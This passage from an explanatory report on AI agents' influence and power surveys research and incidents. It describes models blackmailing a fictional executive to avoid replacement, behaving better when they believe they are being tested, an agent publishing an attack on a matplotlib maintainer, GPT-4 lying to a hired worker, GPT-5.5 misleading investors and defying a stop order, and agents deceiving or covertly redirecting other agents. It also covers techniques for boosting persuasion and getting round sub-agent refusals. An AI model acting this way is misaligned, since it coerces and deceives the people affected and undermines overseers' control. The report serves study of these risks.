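The forecast for scale comes from a line fitted to all the models. The researchers gave some open models the same conversational training, so these differed in little except scale. Among them, the gain was slightly larger than the forecast, at 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in scale. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, scale made no reliable difference. General ability seems to bring some influence, but not much. By this forecast, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two releases of GPT-4o.

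Those releases were probably about the same size and differed in their *post-training*, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. Since Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, we can't tell whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive. The gain may have been a by-product of training for something else, such as more informative answers. The small effect of scale therefore doesn't prove that ordinary improvements leave influence unchanged.

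Training models to be persuasive gave mixed results. The researchers first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which made no significant difference. They then used 56,283 other conversations to train a separate model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o. Anyone who can run such a model and train the predictor may therefore be able to match the persuasiveness of a much larger system.

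In the terminology of self-evolving agents, selecting replies is a change to the scaffold, since it leaves the chatbot's weights alone. The instruction to use information is an even simpler change, and an agent could write it into its own notes after seeing which of its messages worked. An agent that sells to thousands of customers might also collect the data for a predictor as it works. Each of these steps would look like an ordinary performance improvement in the agent's records. A reviewer should therefore check what an agent has learned to do better, because an agent that learns to win people over has both improved itself and become better prepared to influence them.

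All these figures are about opinions. Since effects on opinions didn't predict effects on petition signing, we can't assume that scale or training would change people's actions to the same degree.

### Pressure nobody asked for

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reported experiments on whether models would choose to coerce someone. The researchers put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main version, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair, but nobody told the model to use this information.

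Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models had much lower rates, such as 15% for GPT-4o. Lynch and colleagues also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. When the model was given no goal to pursue and its replacement had the same goals, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4 but about zero for GPT-4.1. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

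These percentages come from a scenario that the researchers had repeatedly revised to get more harmful behaviour out of two Claude models, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents blackmail people at work. The researchers also made other options look hopeless, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. The company reported at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, and that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had them. The experiment shows that a model may turn to coercion without being told to when it seems to have no other way to reach its goal.

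An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another test, the researchers asked the model to first consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the gap suggests that an artificial test could make an agent look safer than it is.

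Since Kyle was fictional, these experiments measure attempts and can't show whether blackmail would have worked. The persuasion experiments measure effects on real people, but the researchers supplied the intention to persuade. To estimate how much influence an agent would gain if left alone, we would need to know how often it tries and how often it succeeds, preferably in the same setting.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it describes other problems in new simulations. In one, a user playing a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to send investors a final notice. It sent 11 notices with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then drafted a reply to an investor's question that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another run of the same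 scenario, GPT-5.5 found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop, although he had told it to stop. The same model misled people at the user's request in the first run and influenced them against his instructions in the second, so knowing which model an agent uses isn't enough to tell whether its influence was requested.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

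In a real case from February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted code for a task that the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the change as a minor potential improvement in performance. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to an article attacking him.

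404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's article, which said nothing was wrong with the code and accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the agent's article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

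If he is right about its purpose, this was coercion, because the agent penalized a refusal. The agent began by reading the maintainer's past work, which could have passed for learning, since it is a sensible way to find out what a project's maintainers want. How the agent was using that work became clear only when the article appeared.

At first nobody knew who ran the agent, and a person could have written or ordered the article. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator claimed that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The operator also claimed not to have commissioned the article or read it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's fourth post on the case, describes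 an agent that ran on a schedule with little supervision and used models from several companies.

If the operator's account is true, the agent chose to attack. The evidence is weaker than in the blackmail experiments, where the researchers published their instructions, because this operator is anonymous and has a reason to avoid blame. The denial also covers only this article. An operator can make such an attack more likely without ordering it, for example by telling an agent to stand up for its work when people criticise it. To judge whether an agent acted on its own, a reviewer needs its full standing instructions as well as the last request it received.

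The AISI hacking incident, in which an agent used fake identities to pressure another maintainer, is better documented. The testers had given the agent a goal but had not asked it to manipulate anyone. In both cases, the agent pressured a person who controlled what went into shared software, and it did not need authority over that person to do so.

### Paying people

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes an early example of an AI system using a hired worker. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, were testing whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one test it needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision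 impairment, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 had human help in this test, which retellings often leave out. The researchers suggested TaskRabbit, and because GPT-4 could not use a web browser, one of them operated the site for it. The model seems to have come up with the excuse itself. The test is therefore better evidence that the model would deceive someone than that it could hire them.

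Agents now need less help hiring people. RentAHuman, a website that appeared in 2026, lets agents search for workers and book them directly through software. People can also post jobs through an ordinary web page. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shop front and collecting a package. The site holds the payment until the customer approves proof that the work is done.

In December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles. A profile shows only that someone signed up, and the homepage doesn't give the number of completed tasks. Far fewer jobs are on offer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active public listings on 20 February, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. The homepage also advertised 12,049 "total bounties", but this figure probably included every worker sought through past and present listings, since one listing can be for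 many workers.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. It recorded what evidence customers demanded, such as proof that a worker had done a physical task, but did not track what workers went on to do. The listings indicate demand better than the number of profiles does, but like the February count, they don't show how many people agents have paid.

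It is also hard to tell how many of the customers are agents. The site gives each listing an identifier that shows whether it came through a direct connection for agents, through other software, or through the web page. YeckehZaare also found that the site labels some customer accounts as agents or bots. But a person can write a job description and have a program post it, and an agent with a browser can use the web page. Because the labels don't show who decided to post a listing, counting the listings with an agent label would give only a rough idea of how often agents choose to hire people.

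Even with perfect records, almost any completed job would count as a large effect under Dahl's formula, because few people would inspect a particular shop front if nobody paid them. When an agent pays a worker, it is more useful to know what the worker did and whether they understood its purpose. Someone who photographs a building for $20 can't easily tell whether the customer is planning an advertisement or a burglary, and agreeing to take the photograph may not mean agreeing to help with either.

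### What happens outside the experiment

The main persuasion experiments used paid participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on people in the US and UK. In ordinary life, people can close the chat window, and most rarely ask a chatbot about politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search, and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The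 other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, this would have meant a shift of about 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

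One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the researchers estimate that the effect was also small, at 0.068 standard deviations, among people who received at least one of the chatbot's arguments. The passages that named basic income had a median of 54 words in the hidden conversations, compared with 212 in the open one, so people had much less to think about.

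Repeated contact didn't make up for this. Surveys during the eight weeks found no clear sign that the effect was growing, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest. People using this chatbot were also somewhat more likely than those using the normal one to think their chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it. An agent that influences people covertly may therefore lose some of the trust it depends on.

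This is good evidence that a company could not easily change political views by altering a popular chatbot's instructions, but the experiment had limits. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion. The participants knew they were in a study and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Eight weeks may also be too short to produce the kind of trust that leads a manager to approve an agent's purchases without reviewing them, and an experiment on one political issue would not detect that trust.

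None of these experiments measures what an agent could do by talking to a very large number of people for a single purpose. The professional canvassers in the comparison with AI had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a model with enough computing power could hold that many at once. It could also choose whom to approach and drop anyone who seemed suspicious of it, while experiments assign people at random and measure the average effect.

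The average can be especially misleading when an agent needs only one person to agree. Suppose that each maintainer of an open-source project has a 1% chance of giving in to a request to approve malicious code. An experiment would probably show a negligible effect. But if an agent approaches 300 maintainers who decide independently, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance would be lower if the maintainers warned each other, so an agent's influence also depends on how well the people it approaches can communicate.

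## Measuring influence over other AI agents

Unlike a person, an AI agent can go through the same conversation again with no memory of the first time. Researchers can show it the same messages hundreds of times, change one detail and count how often its decision changes. Dahl's measure of power is therefore much easier to estimate for agents than for people, at least in a simulation.

### How one agent can move another

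Agents that work together read each other's messages, look things up in shared files and forums, and take assignments from agents that coordinate the work. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread through these channels. One agent treats another's statement as a premise, other agents repeat it, and the repetition makes it look better supported. If an agent stores the claim without checking it, the claim can return in later work. The budget that o3 invented in AI Village spread in a similar way.

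Developers try to limit which text counts as an order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text unless a higher-level instruction grants it. But whether an agent treats a message as an order depends largely on how the surrounding software labels it. When Smith and colleagues had two agents talk to each other, their software presented each agent's messages to the other as if a user had written them. Even an agent that ignores every order in a forum post may still change its plans because of the evidence in the post.

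### Negotiating a meeting

Smith and colleagues ran two experiments in which they told one agent, the influencer, to sway another, the target. Neither agent had authority over the other. As in most of the experiments on people, the results show what agents can do when instructed, but not how often they would try to sway others unprompted.

In the scheduling experiment, each agent arranged a one-hour meeting for a different team leader and could see only that leader's calendar. Each leader preferred one of eight slots, but the other leader was already booked at that time. Exactly one slot was acceptable to both. In one example, one leader wants 11:00, the other wants 13:00, and both are free at 09:00. The influencer scored 1 for its leader's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a slot that was already booked or for no meeting.

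In the baseline runs, both agents had the same instructions to represent their leaders accurately, and they nearly always compromised. In the other runs, the researchers told the influencer to get the preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. They tested six models as influencers against three as targets.

| Influencer's instructions | Runs | Got preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
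|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly (baseline) | 1,981 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 2,064 | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 2,141 | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 2,359 | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

After adjusting for differences between pairs of models, Smith and colleagues estimate that deception raised the influencer's score by about 0.28. Persuasion also had a considerable effect on the targets' decisions. By Dahl's formula, its M for getting the influencer's preferred slot is 0.363 − 0.027, or about 0.34. But the influencer gained nothing on average, because about as many negotiations failed as ended in that slot.

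Most failures under persuasion came when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It offered a slot acceptable to both leaders in 94% of these runs, but the influencer usually turned the offer down because its instructions were to hold out for the preferred slot. If every failed negotiation under persuasion had ended in a compromise, the average score would have been about 0.68. The lack of an average gain is therefore probably due more to those instructions than to any weakness in the influencer's arguments.

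Deception had an advantage because the target couldn't see the other leader's calendar, so it couldn't check an influencer's claim that its leader was busy at 09:00, for example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the influencer's preferred slot in 1% of runs when the influencer used persuasion and 53% when it used deception. An agent that resists arguments may still be easily misled by a false statement it can't verify.

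The coercion results are harder to interpret. The influencer could add a permanent bad review to the other leader's record, or report the target to administrators who might suspend it. But the researchers mistakenly stopped these negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12, and every failure occurred in a run they had cut short. With more time, some targets might have given in. Some influencers also held back. Across all the experiments on coercion, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in only 21 of 4,461 runs, although they were instructed to coerce.

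### Redirecting a colleague's research

In the other experiment, two agents worked on the same AI safety problem, how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. They took turns for up to 16 working sessions and shared files, a leaderboard and a forum, but couldn't message each other directly. In the baseline runs, both agents pursued their assigned lines of research in good faith. In the other runs, one agent, the influencer, had a hidden goal of getting the other, the target, to switch to a different line of research. In one scenario, the influencer had to make a promising early result look too noisy to be worth pursuing.

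A language model read the target's work and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the target had moved towards the influencer's preferred direction. Smith and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.5 as a change of direction. In the baseline runs, between 0% and 16% of targets changed direction, depending on the pair of models. Over 5,787 runs, the hidden goal raised the rate by 21 percentage points.

Influencers varied widely around this average. Four of the eight models had little or no clear effect, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points when the target was another instance of the same model. The experiment doesn't show that the targets did worse research, because the researchers focused on the change of direction and used stored results to evaluate the agents' methods.

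The influencers had instructions not to make anything up, and they rarely did, so a reviewer who checked each forum post for accuracy would have found little wrong. The evidence of manipulation was in their instructions, which told them to use their official research topic as a cover story.

Influence seemed to grow with more contact. In a small pilot with one pair of models, the target changed direction in 20% of 15 runs with 8 sessions, compared with 64% of 207 runs with 16 sessions. Velez and colleagues found no such growth when a chatbot tried to influence people over eight weeks, but their chatbot rarely had a chance to mention its subject, whereas these agents had little else to read about.

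Smith and colleagues also tested agents whose job was to approve or reject the influencer's requests, and all three forms of influence raised approval rates on average.

### How influence spreads, and when it dies out

An agent that has been persuaded of a claim may persuade others. Suppose each agent that adopts a claim passes it to four agents that haven't seen it, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting it. Each adopter then persuades 0.8 others on average, so the claim dies out after about five adoptions, including the first. At 30%, each adopter persuades 1.2 others on average, and the claim can keep spreading until few agents are left to reach.

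Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured these chances directly. They told agents running the small model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether the agents would share it too. When one of three accounts had shared a post supporting the right to own a gun, the agents shared it 82% of the time. For three other posts, on migration and police funding, the figure was at most 23%. In a network of 1,000 agents with about two contacts each, the gun post could spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%. The reach of the other posts in this network grew gradually with the number of agents that shared them at the start, with no such tipping point.

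When each agent had about five contacts, all four posts could reach half the network, but only if 6% to 21% of the agents shared the post at the start. An agent that controlled 60 of the 1,000 accounts might therefore be able to start the easiest of these cascades. The agent in the AISI incident used the same approach on a smaller scale when it invented several identities to pressure a maintainer.

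Agents also respond to who supports a claim and how believable it is. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked agents whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. When the forecast was plausible, an agent became more likely than not to accept it once three of its ten peers had done so if the peers were experts, but it took more than nine if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be highly sceptical never accepted a forecast, however many peers did.

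These researchers also placed 30 agents in a network and added some that would never give up the claim. Once the whole group had accepted the claim, the belief survived even after the researchers removed those added agents. Both this study and Baumann and Starnini's used small models and mostly gave agents a count of their peers' decisions instead of arguments, so the exact numbers may not carry over to stronger agents. But the result suggests that deleting the note where an error started may not get rid of the error, because the agents that copied it can keep one another convinced.

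*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents. In each simulation, a persuader promoted one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds. The other agents could post, comment, repost and follow one another. After each round, the researchers measured each agent's agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1. In half of the simulations, a second persuader argued the opposite side.

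With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. The paper suggests that communication among the other agents weakened the persuader's influence. The agents' starting beliefs may also explain the difference. The researchers set these by each agent's closeness to the persuader, so nearly all agents in the densest network agreed with it from the start and had less room to move.

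Persuasion was also weaker when it went against the opinions a model expressed without social context. On cultural and social norms, both GPT models leaned against the persuader's statements, and their agents still did after ten rounds. A rival persuader weakened persuasion in every model, leaving beliefs much closer to the model's original opinion. With two persuaders, many agents that began neutral swung back and forth between the two sides.

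Despite the paper's title, most of the movement that the researchers could trace was associated with posts the agents saw directly from a persuader. When two persuaders competed, direct posts accounted for a shift of 0.16 to 0.32 over ten rounds. Relayed posts from the second persuader accounted for 0.015 to 0.053, and those from the first accounted for even less. These figures are associations, because the simulation didn't assign posts to agents at random. With a lone persuader, most agents moved, but neither direct nor relayed posts reliably predicted which ones would.

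The agents rarely mentioned that their views had changed, and only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal. A reviewer checking whether one agent has influenced others should therefore ask those agents for their views before and after they interact with it, as well as reading their messages.

### When a sub-agent is a tool

Most of the influence in these experiments was covert or contested, but agents also routinely give each other orders. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a main agent creates a sub-agent by writing its instructions and choosing its model, and can also choose the sub-agent's tools and background information. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes sub-agents as a way to extend an agent's thinking, since each works through its own material and returns only a result. But it also calls each one "a first-class agent in its own right", with its own persona and way of working.

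A sub-agent that exists only for its parent's task counts as a tool under the baseline test. In harder cases, the classification depends on who the other agent works for, where its goal comes from and whether it can refuse.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The two scheduling agents had different principals, so getting one to give up its leader's interests was clearly influence. The two research agents shared a principal, but the target still wasn't an extension of the influencer, because the influencer was diverting it from work that someone else had assigned.

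Permissions can show whose authority an agent is using. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), an employee lets an email agent read her mailbox, but only inside the company's network. If a coordinating agent gets the email agent to read the mailbox from outside, it has used another agent to bypass the employee's condition. By contrast, under the rules quoted in *MS-Eval* (2026), sub-agents normally inherit their parent's tools and permissions. A parent that starts ten of them can do more at once but gains no new access.

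The source of an agent's goal matters more than its model, as copies of the same model show. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary sub-agent starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits its parent's full context. A fork that continues its parent's task is about as close to an extension of the parent as another agent can be. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 redirected another instance of itself in the research experiment, the two had the same weights but different assignments, and one worked against the other.

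The ability to refuse is a less reliable sign of a separate party. A file system can also refuse a request, and asking it again would not count as influencing it. A refusal is better evidence when it reflects a duty to someone else. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and its users as the principals Claude has to consider, and says Claude should not obey blindly. A Claude sub-agent might therefore refuse a harmful task from its parent. But the parent can often get round the refusal if it can choose another model or divide the task into harmless-looking parts. A reviewer should look for such attempts, since they resemble pressing a reluctant colleague more than using a tool.

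The baseline test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a coding agent starts a sub-agent to check its work, and the user merges the code only if the sub-agent approves. The sub-agent would not exist without its parent, so the test would class it as a tool. But the user relies on the sub-agent's judgement, so if the coding agent tells it to ignore a failed test, the coding agent has interfered with a check on itself. The handbook recommends using a fresh sub-agent when independent judgement matters and giving a reviewer tools that can only read files. Neither precaution helps much if the coding agent writes the reviewer's instructions and nobody else reads them.

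## Testing whether one agent's gain is another's loss

Influencing others and leaving them worse off can each happen without the other. People's main worry about power-seeking is that when one party gains power, others may lose it. Some arguments about AI risk are based on the assumption that this will happen, and go straight from the claim that AI systems will gain a great deal of power to the conclusion that humans will lose it. Bales thinks the simple form of this argument confuses two meanings of power.

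### An argument that switches meanings

Domination, or illegitimate power over another party, always has a loser because it requires someone to be dominated. "Power to", or the ability to do things, doesn't require a loser. Bales gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The researcher may become rich and able to do more than before, and the patients who recover may also be able to do more.

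The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power, such as Bostrom's, concern "power to", meaning the ability to achieve goals. But only domination guarantees that someone else loses. Inferring human disempowerment from AI capability alone therefore uses "power" in two senses, one for the AI's gain and another for our loss. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs more support.

Bales distinguishes domination from two other things that could happen to people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One of these can happen without the others. For example, Bales imagines AI systems that leave people most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation of their own. People might live well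 and govern themselves on Earth, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

There are two ways to repair the argument. The first is to show that AI systems would have reason to dominate people. Human labour could help with a system's goals, and people who were left free might switch the system off or build a rival. The second is to show that gaining or using "power to" would itself make people worse off. A system that invents a better way of mining may leave more metal for everyone, while one that takes the easily reached ore leaves less. This second repair doesn't require the system to influence anybody, so it also applies to self-improvement if the improved agent uses up something that people need.

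The first repair works best for systems in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system can't control people, and a very strong one may not want to, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from us. An agent's reasons for controlling people may therefore grow and then shrink as it improves. But a system with no use for people also has one less reason to avoid harming them. The zone may not exist if any system able to control people is already too capable to need them.

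Even inside this range, an AI system might do better by trading than by using force. People could respond to force by trying to shut the system down, using whatever AI systems they still controlled and perhaps allying with its rivals. Trade gets the labour without that risk, and it gives each side something to lose from a fight. (Bales cites research on wars which suggests that having many trading partners can weaken this effect, because a country then depends less on any one of them.)

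It is less clear whether people lose anything by working for an AI system. Amy Allen mentions a view that power over someone isn't domination if that person benefits. Bales thinks it can still be domination if the system uses its power for its own ends, although the benefits may outweigh the harm. Bales's view seems too broad, since many ordinary employers also hire people for their own ends. A reviewer could instead ask whether the worker is free to leave, and what happens to them if they do.

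The losses also depend on whether the AI system's goal is unbounded, such as making as much money as possible. Bales contrasts this with a system that only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute, which needs few resources and has no use for controlling civilisation. Bales concludes that the most extreme kinds of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI systems, and that the case for those assumptions is still speculative.

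### When better play takes power from an opponent

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, by Stavrianos, gives a mathematical account of when one party's gain is another's loss. Alex Turner, who helped develop the single-agent version of POWER, supervised the work. With several players, a player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect if everyone else kept to their present strategies, averaged, as before, over the goals the player might have.

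In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, so one player can gain only if another loses. Stavrianos proves that in any such game with n players

POWER(1) + POWER(2) + … + POWER(n) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

In matching pennies, a simple example, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. Each player has only one goal, so there is nothing to average over.

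| Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Matcher's average score | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At first, the matcher shows heads 80% of the time and the opponent tosses a fair coin. The matcher can't score above 0.5 whatever it does, so its POWER is 0.5. The opponent also scores 0.5, but it could score 0.8 by always showing tails, so its POWER is 0.8. The two POWERs add up to 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the total reward.

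The extra 0.3 is what the opponent could gain by switching to its best reply. A player's POWER is its present score plus whatever it could gain from such a switch. Since the scores always add up to c, the POWERs add up to c plus all the players' possible gains, which are zero in a Nash equilibrium.

In the second row, the matcher has learned to show heads half the time. Its own score and POWER haven't changed, but its opponent's POWER has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) notes that people often define power as the capacity to alter another's behaviour or welfare. By learning, the matcher took away an opportunity its opponent hadn't used, but it didn't alter the opponent's behaviour or welfare, since the opponent still tosses a coin and wins half the time.

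Such a loss isn't always bad. If the maintainer of an open-source project learns to recognise malicious code, attackers lose POWER and the software's users are better off.

In a comment on the post, Stavrianos says that better play leaves an agent's own POWER unchanged and lowers its opponents'. The first part follows from the definition, but the second isn't always true. In the third row, the opponent has noticed the matcher's habit and always shows tails. This raises the opponent's score from 0.5 to 0.8 but makes it predictable. The matcher could now win every round by showing tails, so its POWER has doubled. Better play therefore lowers opponents' POWER when an agent corrects its own mistakes, but may raise their POWER when the agent learns to exploit theirs.

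Under this definition, as long as the rules stay the same, a player's POWER can rise only if other players change what they do. The matcher can't raise its POWER by practising, but it can by persuading its opponent to always show tails. A new tool can also raise its POWER if the tool adds a move that the rules didn't previously allow.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) similarly makes an agent's power depend on the preferences of others and not on its own. In a yes-or-no vote, an agent can choose between two outcomes if its vote is decisive, but otherwise it has only one. For example, if both other members of a three-member committee support a plan, the agent's vote makes no difference, but if it persuades one of them to oppose the plan, its vote becomes decisive.

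Stavrianos's definition leaves out one important kind of influence. Turner points out in a comment that it doesn't cover what a player can gain by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who is sure to tear off the steering wheel can bully the other into swerving, which is close to coercion. The definition misses this kind of influence because it holds the other driver's strategy fixed.

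### When interests overlap

Now suppose both players get 1 when the coins match and 0 when they differ. If the first player shows heads 80% of the time and the second tosses its coin, their POWERs are again 0.5 and 0.8. But if the second player learns to always show heads, the first player's POWER rises to 1 and both players' scores rise from 0.5 to 0.8, so the second player's improvement also helps the first.

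Players with identical rewards also have to coordinate for their POWERs to add up to the best total they could have. If both choose by tossing coins, each has a POWER of only 0.5, and neither can do better without the other's help. Stavrianos suspects that identical rewards are enough to reach the best total, but this can't hold for every pair of strategies.

Most people and AI agents have interests that partly overlap, and the theorem doesn't cover them. It also matters whether they need the same things. *lower stakes alignment scenario* describes a universe with an AI system confined to one half and people in the other. The system has no general reason to seek power over those people, though giving it good goals would still be hard. But real agents share things with us, such as computers, money and other people's attention.

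In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), at the company Gladstone AI, studied agents with unrelated goals in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which agents move between the squares of a grid. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent learned first, practising with many randomly chosen goals while the AI agent moved at random. The researchers then froze the human agent's strategies and trained the AI agent to do as well as it could against them. This represents an AI system that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still.

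The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions in a 31-square maze. The AI's POWER was how well it could do against the frozen human, and the human's was how well its old strategies now worked. They measured the correlation between the two values. A correlation near 1 would mean positions that are good for one agent are also good for the other, and a correlation near −1 would mean they are bad for the other.

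| How far ahead the agents plan | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| A short way (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A long way (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent aimed to oppose the other. In one example from the top left of the table, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more moves to choose from.

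Adding a rule that the agents couldn't share a square had opposite effects depending on how far ahead they planned. When they planned only a short way ahead, both did better by keeping apart, which gave them a small common interest. When they planned a long way ahead, the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest in the positions that gave it this option. The researchers noticed that the option became visible fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. Trapping the human clearly leaves them with less power, but it isn't influence in the sense used here because it doesn't work through the human's decisions.

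Some of this competition comes from how the researchers set up the goals. They gave each agent a random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so each time the AI moved, the human agent faced a new set of rewards. Real goals are usually more separate. For example, someone who wants a clean park doesn't care where a coding agent keeps its files. The human agent also couldn't adapt to the AI, as a real person would. Harris calls the results anecdotal examples and reports that in early tests the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human agent was learning. When the two agents had identical goals, their POWERs were perfectly aligned.

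The correlations also compare positions in the maze, so they don't show how much the human lost because the AI had learned. To measure that, we would need to pair the same human with a trained AI and with an untrained one. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison in a simulation with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's *empowerment*, which measures how much a party's actions affect what happens later. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

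The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant had no goal that concerned the bystander, but some of the actions it took to help the user got in the bystander's way. Yang and colleagues compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't meet.

More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Across the same layouts, the percentage in which the bystander lost anything varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so a better objective might let an assistant become more capable without harming bystanders more. These percentages don't show how serious the losses were. As in the maze, the bystander couldn't change its behaviour in response.

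### Ability compared with everyone else's

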